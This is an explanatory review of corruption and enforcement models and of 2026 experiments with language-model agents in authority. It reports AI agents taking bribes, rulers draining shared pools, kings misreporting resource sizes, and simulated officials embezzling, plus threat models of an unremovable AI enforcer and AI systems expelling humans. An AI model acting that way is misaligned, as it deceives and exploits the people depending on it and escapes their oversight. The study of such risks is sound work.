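In simulations with 50 players and 10 umpires, these cycles continued indefinitely, and honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by a little over two to one on average. In larger populations with more random experimentation, the cycles could settle into a steady level of corruption. Corruption persisted in both cases, so the model contradicts the ideas that corruption destroys the system containing it and that a society can eliminate it permanently.

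The recovery depends on a low cost of checking. If checking cost 0.29 instead of 0.1, only 27.5% of players would check when all the umpires were corrupt. By the same formulas, a corrupt umpire would then average 0.42 a game and an honest one 0.40, so honest umpires could not return.

This result also depends on players being able to avoid a corrupt umpire. Lee and colleagues compare the players who check on the umpire to an international company that decides against opening a store in a corrupt country. If players had to use the umpire whatever they found out, a corrupt umpire whose clients all cheated would collect 0.8 a game in fees and bribes, twice an honest umpire's income. Similarly, an AI agent in charge of a port that handles all of an island's trade would not lose clients by taking bribes.

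The umpires in this model are short-sighted, and Lee and colleagues find similar cycles with a single umpire that always picks whatever pays best at the moment. An umpire that looked further ahead would see that corruption drives clients away, and might well stay honest to keep its fees. This is probably the best support for the optimists in these models, since a powerful agent could be better than people at foreseeing such losses. But the argument depends on clients being able to leave, and a powerful agent might be able to stop them.

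Foresight can also lead a hostile party to keep a system going for a while. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) models an outsider that profits from the gap between what others could earn by cooperating and what they earn once cooperation collapses. It collects only once, when it triggers the collapse. Suppose it could collect 10 today or 20 next year, and that keeping cooperation going but fragile until then costs 3 today. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15, which is more than 10, so the outsider preserves the system for now and plans to destroy it later. In such a case, step 3 of the argument, that a powerful agent would want its system to last, could hold for years and then fail.

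### Punishers who break the rules themselves

An enforcer can be corrupt by taking bribes, or by punishing cheats while also cheating. Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán studied the second kind of corruption in *Power and Corruption* (2011) and concluded that such enforcers can keep other people honest.

Players in the model meet in pairs. Each player either cooperates or cheats, and either punishes cheaters or leaves them alone, which makes four types. Punishing lowers a player's payoff, but punishers who cheat receive a smaller penalty than cheaters who don't punish. This privilege makes it worthwhile to be a punisher.

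The later simulations by Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, supply convenient numbers. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator loses 1. Punishing costs 0.2. If an ordinary cheat loses 6 when punished, the outcome depends on how much a cheating punisher loses:

| Penalty for a cheating punisher | Mix at the corrupt equilibrium | Average payoff |
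|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% cooperators, 32% cheating punishers | 1.03 |
| 2 | 37.5% cooperators, 62.5% cheating punishers | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | cheating punishers only | −0.70 |

With a small privilege, about two thirds of the population cooperates, and the average payoff is roughly half of what universal cooperation would bring. With a large one, the punishers take over. They all cheat and all give up some payoff to punish one another, which leaves them worse off than a population of ordinary cheats, who get 0. Wilkins (2011) drew the lesson, in the blog post *Egypt Week* from the time of that year's uprising in Egypt, that societies can tolerate some hypocrisy from their leaders, but too much destroys collective action.

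Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán suggested that policymakers might use corruption to benefit society by always punishing enforcers more leniently than others. Duéñez-Guzmán later revised this view with Sadedin, partly because actual corruption tends to go with less trust and investment. They added to the model a very small transfer from each non-punishing cooperator to any punisher it meets. They meant this to represent the slight rise in status people gain by showing anger at injustice, though a tax that pays for a police force would work as well.

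A payment of 0.01 lets a population of honest punishers sustain itself. If they all cooperate, they have nobody to punish and get 2 each. A cooperator among them who doesn't punish gets 1.99 because of the payment. With the penalties in the first row of the table, an ordinary cheat gets 4 − 6 = −2 and a cheating punisher gets 4 − 5 = −1. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin call this state righteousness. A population that starts in it stays there if both penalties exceed the temptation to cheat, which is 4 − 2 = 2 here, even if cheating punishers are penalized less than ordinary cheats.

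Reaching righteousness is harder. Simulations that started with nearly everyone cooperating and nobody punishing ended in general cheating or in corruption, never in righteousness. Righteousness was most likely when the population started as cheating punishers and penalties were harsh and equal, with up to 80% of those runs ending in it. Equal penalties matter because cheating punishers survive only if an ordinary cheat's penalty is larger than theirs plus the cost of punishing. In the example, corruption is no longer an equilibrium if their penalty rises from 5 to 6. Righteousness was less likely when cheating punishers were punished much more severely than ordinary cheats.

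The model's weak point is that it makes payment automatic. Suppose some cooperators stop paying. In a righteous population they do as well as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance, and once nobody pays, the honest punishers lose their advantage. The free-rider problem has moved from punishing to paying for punishment. Human designers could fix this for an AI enforcer by funding it with compulsory taxes, provided that they could still change its penalties and treat its offences like anyone else's. But a powerful agent is by definition one that others cannot easily punish, so its penalty for cheating is close to zero. This puts it in the last row of the table, where corruption is worst.

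### Honest and corrupt equilibria in the same society

With penalties of 6 and 5, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's model has three stable outcomes, and which one a population reaches depends on its starting point. In the first, everyone punishes and cooperates, for a payoff of 2. In the second, punishers who cheat exploit cooperators, for an average payoff of about 1. In the third, everyone cheats and gets nothing.

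*How Corruption May Corrupt* (Jens Andvig and Karl Ove Moene, 1990) describes a similar situation in bureaucracies, where an official who takes bribes runs less risk if the superior who might find out takes bribes too.

Suppose a bribe is worth 4 to an official, and the official's superior has an even chance of discovering it. An honest superior imposes a penalty of 10, while a corrupt one settles for a payment of 2. The expected cost of taking the bribe is 5 if nobody else is corrupt, so the official refuses, and 1 if everybody else is, so the official accepts. The tipping point is where a quarter of superiors are corrupt, because the expected cost then equals the value of the bribe. Two ministries with the same laws and pay could therefore differ completely, with one staying honest and the other staying corrupt.

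A powerful agent might have a good reason to punish corruption in these circumstances, because a short campaign would make a permanent change. If it drove the share of corrupt officials from 60% to below 25%, officials would begin to keep one another honest, and the agent could stop. But for the same reason, a brief lapse in enforcement could ruin an honest ministry. An agent that profited from the bribes could also push the ministry over the tipping point into corruption with just as little effort.

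Liu and Chen (2022), in *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors*, model a public-goods game with bribery. A group picks one member at random as leader, who may punish others, take bribes or do nothing. When the multiplier on pooled contributions is low, the only stable outcome is that no one contributes. In a middle range, full contribution is also stable, and above that range it is the only stable outcome.

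In this model, bribery reduces cooperation if contributors are more likely to pay bribes than withholders are, and increases it if withholders are more likely to pay. This odd-looking result arises because a bribe works like an extra tax on whichever group pays it, without lowering the payer's chance of punishment. The model describes extortion fairly well, as when an inspector demands money from honest and dishonest merchants alike, but it leaves out the usual reason for bribing an enforcer, which is to avoid punishment.

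### One enforcer or many

Models without bribery tend to favour a single central authority because it can solve second-order free riding by fining everyone who doesn't help fund its work. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) added bribery to a model of this type and got the opposite result.

In Abdallah and colleagues' simulations, players from a population of 100 meet in groups of five and can each put 1 coin into a pool that triples. Some contributors also pay 0.7 to a central authority. Others, called peer-punishers, contribute to the pool and fine free riders themselves. The authority fines the peer-punishers too, because they haven't paid it. Corruptors contribute nothing and pay the authority 0.35 to avoid being fined.

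Without corruptors, the players who fund the authority take over, and heavier fines help them. Once corruptors are added, heavy fines instead lead the authority to drive out the peer-punishers, the only players able to punish a corruptor. In the long run, about 35% of the population funds the authority, 20% refuses to play and 19% are corruptors. With light fines, peer-punishers survive and make up about 93% of the population.

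Abdallah and colleagues then allowed players to both fund the authority and fine free riders directly. These hybrids escaped the authority's fines, and they made up about 96% of the population even when those fines were heavy.

The authority in this model is a mechanism that accepts every bribe and has no interests of its own, so the model doesn't show whether an authority that wanted the group to prosper would behave better. It does give a reason to doubt that one powerful enforcer is enough. If an AI agent took over all enforcement and prevented anyone else from punishing offenders, whoever managed to bribe or deceive it would face no other check.

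### Mutual protection among several strong parties

Several strong parties might also protect one another from predation without an enforcer above them. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyses when such an arrangement holds. Each party has a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the total power can expel the rest and take their share, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel more members later. A coalition is self-enforcing if no group within it is both able and willing to expel the others.

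If three parties have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them outweigh the third. But if 4 and 5 expelled 3, the party with 5 would outweigh its remaining partner and expel it next. The party with 4 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three parties stay. Each protects the others only to avoid becoming the next victim, so they don't need to be fair-minded.

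If a party with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22. The original three have a majority with 12, and they know that they can live safely with one another afterwards, so they expel the newcomer. It cannot save itself by winning over one or two of them, because it would outweigh them and could expel them later. If the newcomer instead has a power of 13, it holds a majority of the total of 25 alone and expels the other three.

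| Power of the fourth party | Power of the original three together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | The three expel the fourth party |
| 13 | 12 | The fourth party rules alone |

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that, when power is fairly equal and a majority decides, only coalitions of certain sizes (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on) can rule. Four roughly equal parties don't stay together, because three of them can expel the fourth and then be secure. Seven do stay together, because a majority of four, five or six would soon split again, so the members who would be expelled next refuse to join it. Adding one more strong party can therefore make a stable group unstable.

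This reasoning somewhat supports the hope that several powerful AI systems would restrain one another, though the restraint would last only as long as the balance of power. If the party with a power of 5 grew to 8 while the others stayed at 3 and 4, it would outweigh them both and could expel them. The other two could attack it before it grew that strong, but the party with 4 could then expel the party with 3. The model also holds everyone's power fixed, whereas AI systems may be able to gain power quickly by acquiring more computers.

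The balance also doesn't protect parties too weak to affect it. Suppose people have a power of 0.5 alongside AI systems with powers of 3, 4 and 5. People can't replace any of the AI systems in the balance, because in a group of people and two systems, the stronger system would have more power than the people and the weaker system combined. The three systems can therefore expel the people and remain as safe from one another as before.

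## Laboratory experiments with people

In the models, punishment is hard to sustain because the punisher gives something up for a benefit that everyone shares. In experiments, many people punish free riders anyway. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each player got 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a pool. Every token in the pool paid each group member 0.4 tokens, so contributing a token cost the contributor 0.6 tokens and gave the group as a whole a net gain of 0.6.

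The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce their earnings. Paying 1 token cut another player's earnings for that round by 10%, and paying 30 wiped them out. Some groups kept the same members throughout, while the computer reshuffled others every round. These are the average contributions, out of 20:

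| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more heavily the others punished that player. At first, punishment made groups poorer. Groups with fixed members earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, but groups whose members were reshuffled did so only in the last two rounds.

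These results support the five-step argument less than they seem to. Fehr and Gächter point out that purely selfish players would never punish in this game, because punishing costs them money and gains them nothing. They think people punish because they hate being the "sucker" who pays while others free ride. A self-interested agent of the kind the five steps describe could lack the motive that made the students punish.

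Contributions in the groups without punishment fell almost to zero, but these groups also did not fail in the sense that step 1 requires, because nothing in the game could end a group.

### Leaving the group that tolerates free riders

A group can end if its members can leave for a better one. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach gave players that option in a 2006 experiment, which Gürerk (2007) also describes in the thesis *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. The 84 players were divided into seven populations of 12, and at the start of each of 30 rounds, every player chose between two groups. Both groups played a public-goods game in which the pool grew by 60% before the members split it. In one group, members could then spend a token to make another member lose 3 tokens or gain 1. The other group had neither option.

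Only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions in the first round, and they earned less there, 38.1 tokens on average against 44.4 in the group without sanctions. But at least 15% of all players were willing to contribute heavily and to punish those who didn't. From the fifth round, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the group without them. By the last round, 93% of players had chosen the group with sanctions. Over the whole experiment, members contributed 18.3 tokens a round in the group with sanctions and 2.9 in the group without them.

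Of the players who switched to the group with sanctions, 63% punished someone as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by leaving that to others. As contributions rose, there was less to punish, and towards the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who didn't. Henrich and Boyd's model of conformity relies on the disadvantage to punishers shrinking in this way.

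The result has held up fairly well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The results in five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of players ended up in the group with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw, members of that group did not earn significantly more in the last round than players in the other group. More than half of the players in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round, so the early reluctance seen in the original experiment did not recur.

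This is the best laboratory evidence that systems which tolerate bad behaviour lose their members. The result depends on players having a free exit every round and a better group to join. Without a second group, players in the tolerant one could have kept contributing nothing and collecting 40 tokens a round indefinitely. The bad behaviour was also free riding, which is milder than corruption or predation.

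Gürerk's other experiments bear on step 4, the claim that penalties are the best means of keeping a system going. When the alternative was a group whose members could only reward one another, cooperation in that group started fairly high and then decayed. Members mostly rewarded people who were already contributing, which did little to change the free riders. In *When to Leave Carrots for Sticks* (Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch, 2020), players could move between a rewarding and a punishing group. Most began with rewards, but a substantial number later joined the punishing group, where the threat of punishment was enough to produce high contributions. These games support step 4 reasonably well, at least against rewards. None of them offered a way to remove the temptation itself, as abolishing permits would for an inspector who sells them.

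### Punishing the people who contribute

All of those results came from European laboratories. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a very similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, and in some of the cities punishment did no good at all. Groups of four kept the same members for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and a punisher could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, in seven of the cities:

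| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The difference came mainly from what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Students in all the cities punished free riders to a broadly similar degree. But students in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh also spent heavily on punishing contributors, while students in Boston spent very little on it. Across the 16 cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

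Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of high contributors. Players did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects, and people who had just lost tokens to punishment were more inclined to punish contributors in the next round. Where punishing contributors was common, free riders had less reason to contribute more, since doing so did not protect them from punishment. In 5 of the 16 cities, allowing punishment did not significantly change contributions, and those that started low stayed low for all ten rounds.

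Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. The direction of causation is unclear. People who cannot rely on courts may learn to take revenge, or a habit of revenge may make courts harder to establish. Either way, being able to punish helps a group only if its members mostly agree on who deserves punishment. Someone who saw only the Zurich results would badly misjudge what the same rules would do in Athens. This kind of error could make step 2 fail even for a well-read AI agent.

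### Handing punishment to one person

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that antisocial punishment is one reason modern states discourage revenge and do the punishing themselves. Experiments give this some support. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, antisocial punishment almost vanished when judges decided on punishments. When players had no chance to agree on what people ought to contribute, a group with an elected judge became the most popular choice.

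Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) recruited 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives for *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*. The farmers played a public-goods game in which one person, the monitor, could punish. Some groups elected their monitor, and others got one by lottery. Having a monitor raised contributions, and the farmers responded more to an elected monitor than to a randomly chosen one.

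The two kinds of monitor had the same powers, so the fines alone cannot explain the difference. People seem to comply more readily with an authority they helped choose. An AI enforcer that took its position without anyone's consent might therefore need harsher penalties to get the same contributions.

An election normally also lets people dismiss an official who abuses the job. An AI agent could win the first vote and then become impossible to remove, so its authority would at first look legitimate even though people had lost this check on it. The Ugandan result is about how people respond to an enforcer, not whether the enforcer stays honest, and the monitors' game did not include bribery.

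### Allowing bribes

Muthukrishna (2018) argues in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* that corruption is cooperation on a small scale that undermines cooperation on a larger one. When a smuggler bribes an inspector, the two cooperate with each other but harm everyone who depends on the customs revenue.

Muthukrishna, Francois and two colleagues had already built this conflict into a laboratory game, reported in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (2017). The 274 participants played a public-goods game in which a leader, drawn at random each round, could punish the other players. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader money. The leader saw what each player had put into the pool and what that player was offering, then chose whether to accept the offer, punish the player or do nothing.

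Allowing bribes reduced contributions to the pool by 25%. In games without bribery, leaders who can punish more heavily normally get people to contribute more, but when bribes were possible, groups with stronger leaders contributed less.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a player has 10 coins. A leader who can fine that player 2 coins can extract a bribe of at most 2, because the player would rather take the fine than pay more. A leader who can fine the player 9 coins can extract nearly 9, which leaves the player almost nothing to put into the pool. The leader can use the same power to punish free riders or to extort bribes, depending on what the leader wants. The obvious way to make an AI enforcer effective is to give it more power, but that would also let it extract larger bribes.

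Muthukrishna and colleagues also tried two kinds of anti-corruption measures: making leaders' actions transparent, and having leaders invest in the pool themselves, which gives them a small version of Olson's encompassing interest. Both kinds could help, but where leaders had little power to punish and the pool's return was poor, the measures lowered contributions even further.

Publicity could do harm in those conditions. Players who learn that their leader takes bribes may conclude that everybody pays them, and start paying them too. A leader with little power cannot force them to contribute again, and a pool with low returns gives them little reason to do so voluntarily. Low returns also weaken the effect of the leader's own stake, because the leader loses less if the pool is empty. Someone planning to keep an AI enforcer honest by publishing its decisions would first want to know what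 people could do with the information.

Participants who had grown up in more corrupt societies were more likely to accept bribes in the game, even though everyone faced the same rules and payoffs. In 2026 researchers ran a version of the game with AI players.

### Enforcers whom nobody can remove

No player in these experiments held lasting power over the others. Leaders in Muthukrishna's experiment could lose the role after a single round and then face another leader's punishment. This may have made them greedier than a permanent enforcer, because a leader for one round is closer to Olson's roving bandit than to his settled one. It may also have restrained them, since a leader who extorted heavily might be extorted a few minutes later. The experiment cannot separate these effects, so the 25% fall is a poor guide to what a permanent enforcer would do.

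The sums were also small: Fehr and Gächter's students took home about $32 each for two hours, including a fee for turning up. A person may well refuse an improper gain of a few dollars in order to feel decent, but might not refuse a fortune. The games are therefore better evidence that people will accept bribes than that those who refuse small bribes would also refuse large ones.

In a more encouraging experiment, Gürerk gave team leaders a choice between rewarding their teammates and punishing them. Nearly all of the leaders began with rewards, but most eventually chose punishment, and under punishment both leaders and teammates kept contributing at a high level. The leaders did not use their position to free-ride, but their teammates could still have stopped contributing, so a leader who wanted them to continue had to avoid provoking them.

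The ability to leave would restrain a stronger party less than Gürerk's migration results might suggest. In that game, each member of a group of 12 earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody is punished. If one member is immune to punishment and contributes nothing, that member earns about 69 and the other eleven earn about 49 each. The eleven would earn only 40 each in the group without sanctions, where nobody contributes, so they would stay if they cared only about tokens.

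The immune member could then demand another 9 tokens a round from each of the eleven, and they would still be slightly better off staying. The immune member would then earn about 168 tokens, more than three times what an honest member earns when everyone contributes. This is the "skimming" that Thompson expects from an AI whose victims can move to a rival's territory. People who resent being exploited might leave over a smaller demand, even if they would earn less by leaving.

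## Experiments with AI agents that hold authority

Nobody held power for long in the games with people, but researchers can keep an AI agent in charge for a whole game and give the other players no way to punish it. In 2026 they put language-model agents in charge of fines, shared resources and the ministries of imaginary governments. The stakes were still only points, but the agents' behaviour is directly relevant to the enforcer and ruler roles.

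### Enforcers who can take payments

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports 4,320 games based on a bribery game that Muthukrishna and colleagues had run with human players. Five players each received 10 points a round for 15 rounds and chose how much to put into a pool. Each point in the pool gave every player 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the version. One player led the group throughout and could fine the others. In each game, all the players were copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, instructed to maximise their own earnings.

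The games came in three kinds:

- In the punishment games, the leader could fine members, but nobody could make payments.
- In the transfer games, members could also offer points to the leader or to one another, with a private note attached.
- In the adversary games, a scripted player contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round.

The leaders' instructions varied too. Self-interested leaders had no goal beyond their own earnings. Baltaji and Varshney told "mixed" leaders to maximise the group's combined earnings as well as their own, and "group-first" leaders to put the group's earnings first whenever the two conflicted.

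A leader could accept a payment and still fine the member who sent it, and fining cost the leader nothing. A leader that cared only about its own earnings could therefore have kept the money and punished free riders anyway. Luna leaders mostly let payers off. These are the average fines they imposed in the transfer games on members who contributed nothing:

| Leader's instructions | Member offered nothing | Member offered a payment |
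|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Mixed | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group-first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

A member who keeps all 10 points gains 3 to 7 points, depending on the pool's return. A fine of 7.7 cancels that gain, but a fine of 1.8 plus a payment of 1 does not. Under mixed and group-first leaders, the average fine was too small to deter free riding even when the member offered nothing. Telling a leader to look after the group reduced how much a member could save by bribing, but mainly because the leader punished everyone more lightly.

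Part of the gap may come from which games members chose to pay in, because members decided when to make offers and the averages combine games with different returns and different limits on fines. However, Luna leaders were also more lenient toward payers at every level of contribution above zero.

This leniency was a bad deal for the leaders, because a leader loses at least 3 points when a member withholds 10, and a payment of 1 does not make up for that. Luna members who paid a self-interested leader and escaped a fine did the same again in the next round about three quarters of the time. When the leader rejected an offer, the member's next contribution rose by 2.9 points on average. By the earlier bribery arithmetic, an enforcer with this much at stake should refuse bribes. Luna did not recognise how corruption harmed it and act accordingly, as the optimists need an agent to do.

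Bribes were rare, though. When offers were secret, ordinary members offered self-interested leaders only about 0.05 points a round, so they made an offer in at most one round out of 20. Allowing payments cut those members' average contribution from 7.5 points to 6.3. Even if every member who made an offer had contributed nothing that round, the average would have fallen by only about 0.4 points, so bribery probably explains less than half of the drop.

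In Haiku groups, members almost never offered bribes, and leaders gave no comparable discount to those who did. Self-interested Haiku leaders still raised their fines by about a quarter once payments were possible, and contributions fell by 16%. In the punishment games, members gave 6.2 points a round under self-interested leaders and 2.1 under group-first ones. A plausible reason is that fined points leave the game, so a leader that counts them as a loss to the group may fine too little to change anyone's behaviour.

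The next table gives each group's combined earnings per round. A group would earn 50 if nobody contributed, and an average of 125 across the versions if everybody contributed everything.

| Model and leader | Punishment games | Transfer games | Adversary games | Adversary games, public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, self-interested | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, mixed | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
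| Luna, group-first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, self-interested | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Haiku, mixed | 75.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Haiku, group-first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Group-first instructions produced the best results for Luna's groups in every kind of game, but did not make its leaders impartial. Haiku's groups did worst under these instructions in the punishment and transfer games, so the instructions seem to have harmed them.

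### Publishing the record

In half of the games, everyone could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's replies and the fines. This public record did not harm Luna groups in games that did not allow payments. Under self-interested leaders, those groups earned 98.4 points a round with the record and 92.5 without it. In games that allowed payments, the record lowered earnings under self-interested Luna leaders by 7%, and members' offers to those leaders roughly quadrupled. The only clear improvement was in Haiku groups with group-first leaders, which earned 9% more with the record.

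Publicity was most harmful when the scripted free rider was present. Under self-interested Luna leaders, members cut their contributions from 6.3 points to about 3.2. Group earnings fell significantly for every combination of model and leader except Luna with group-first instructions.

Luna members could see that a player who contributed nothing and paid 1 point went unpunished. Haiku leaders did punish the free rider, but some of their groups still contributed less, so seeing someone withhold may be discouraging in itself. Baltaji and Varshney released all the information together, so it is impossible to tell which part did the harm. Members who saw a leader take bribes also could not remove that leader.

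*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found a small benefit from openness in a similar game, in which a manager could reward or punish four workers. When everyone could see the manager's punishments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 always contributed roughly what they had promised. When punishment was anonymous, they broke between 2% and 4% of their promises. With five trials per condition, differences this small could be chance. Even if they are real, the two studies are compatible, because seeing offenders punished may deter people even if seeing them buy their way out encourages imitation.

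Their game also gives some support to step 4, the claim that penalties are an effective way to keep a system going. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of rounds with neither a manager nor a way to communicate, and in 100% with a manager and full communication. But communication without a manager raised the rate to 95%, so it accounted for most of the increase.

### Rulers who can empty the pool

Olson's stationary bandit limits what he takes because he expects to collect again next year. Borah (2026) gave AI agents a similar choice in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Ordinary players can each take up to $30 per round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a limit of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. In some games, a "king" moves last and can take everything left in the pool. In others, a "boss" also moves last but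 keeps the $30 limit.

Each player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the whole group leaves behind. Suppose the king's three subjects take $15 each, which leaves $75. The king can take all of it and earn $25 once, or take only $15 and earn $20, in which case the pool refills and it can earn the same again in the next round. Thompson's formula for a ruler choosing between a regular tax and a single seizure implies that any king with a discount factor above 0.2 should take only the $15 in a long game.

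Most of the models failed this easy test. When all four players were equals, 10 of the 11 models kept the pool from collapsing for 12 rounds in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash did so in every run, and seven models never did. GPT-4o-mini kings took about $73 on average in the first round, and the pool collapsed almost at once. In o4-mini's games, the subjects also took more than a sustainable share every round, so the king was not solely responsible. Borah ran each game only five times per model, but many of the differences are too large to be noise.

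When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost the same, so they were not simply acting out stories about greedy kings.

Even GPT-4o showed restraint only until the final round. In the runs that lasted all 12 rounds, its king took modest amounts for 11 rounds and then about $75 in the last. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month. Olson's theory predicts the same behavior from a ruler whose reign is about to end.

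In the earlier experiment on which Borah based the design, human kings took about $18 on average. They played only once, so they had no later rounds to protect. In the first round, GPT-4o took about $17 and OpenAI's o3 about $13, but the other four models in this comparison took between $26 and $73, even though a full pool would have paid them for 11 more rounds. The comparison is rough because what a king can take depends on what its subjects have left.

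Limiting the ruler's power worked better than relying on its judgement. Across six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. GPT-5's pool lasted all 12 rounds with a boss and less than 4 with a king. But the game's software enforced the limit on the boss, and somebody would have to enforce a similar limit on a powerful agent that resisted it.

In another version, the king announced the size of the pool before its subjects chose how much to take. Kings played by six models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. The false figures raised the king's share but did not significantly shorten the time the pool lasted. People who depend on a powerful agent for information about a shared resource would have trouble noticing this kind of predation.

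### Choosing the leader by election

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Groups of LLM agents harvested a shared resource for up to six cycles. Before each cycle, candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders, and about 35% longer than groups with a fixed leader.

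The researchers wrote each candidate's character into its instructions, and much of the result depends on that. The table shows groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

| Leadership | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Group's total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected leader | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent leader, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |
| Permanent leader, concerned for the group | 5.8 | 221 |

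Groups with a permanent leader of good character did better than groups that held elections. Voting helped mainly by letting groups avoid bad leaders, and competitive candidates often received no votes. It helped much less when candidates could hide their character. When Faulkner and colleagues allowed agents to lie and three of the four candidates were self-interested, GPT-4o groups with elections survived 1.8 cycles, about the same as groups without leaders. The leaders could not fine anyone, so these elections did not test whether voters can restrain a corrupt enforcer.

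In the game that Seyedin and colleagues designed, elected managers did have that power, and voters almost never removed them. Single-model groups kept the first elected manager in all 27 later votes, and mixed-model groups changed managers in 4 of 48. Opponents usually split their votes among several challengers, which let the manager win with the largest share. Voters in single-model groups also had little to gain from a change, since every challenger was a copy of the same model. The same would be true of an electorate choosing among copies of one AI system.

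Paying the manager encouraged agents to bargain for the job. When the manager earned a salary of 5 tokens a round, Qwen Plus's private "deal offers" rose from 12 to 26 per 100 chances to send one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 20 to 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 made a few offers, but only when there was a salary, and GPT-4o made none in either case.

Many of these deals may have been innocent. One message in the category proposed that two players contribute 10 tokens each. In another, Claude campaigned in an ordinary way, asking for a vote and promising to reward those who cooperated. Claude's groups also earned more than any other model's. When the researchers could trace a promise to trade a vote for a reward, the two sides carried out the trade only 18% of the time. Agents did compete harder for an office that paid, but the study is weak evidence that they corrupted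 the office.

### A simulated government

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) simulated whole governments. Between 21 and 28 agents played institutions such as the treasury, the central bank and parliament, each with its own goals and powers. Another program passed messages between them and decided the results of their actions.

Each government had one of three structures, which the researchers labelled communist, socialist and US federal. The communist version concentrated authority in a central executive that planned the economy. The socialist version combined an elected parliament with a mixed economy, and the federal version divided power among three branches. None was meant to represent a real country.

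A separate AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts. The table gives the percentage of runs that showed "core corruption", meaning that at least one segment contained sufficiently serious bribery, embezzlement, nepotism or a similar offence. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
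|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

In Vedanta and Kumaraguru's experiments, corruption varied more between models than between government structures, although they conclude that structure matters more except where a model is corrupt under every structure. Averaged over the three structures, the models range from 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen. Averaged over the six models, the structures range from 57% to 74%. Without the Qwen model, which reached 100% under every structure, the models still range from 23% to 93% and the structures from 48% to 69%.

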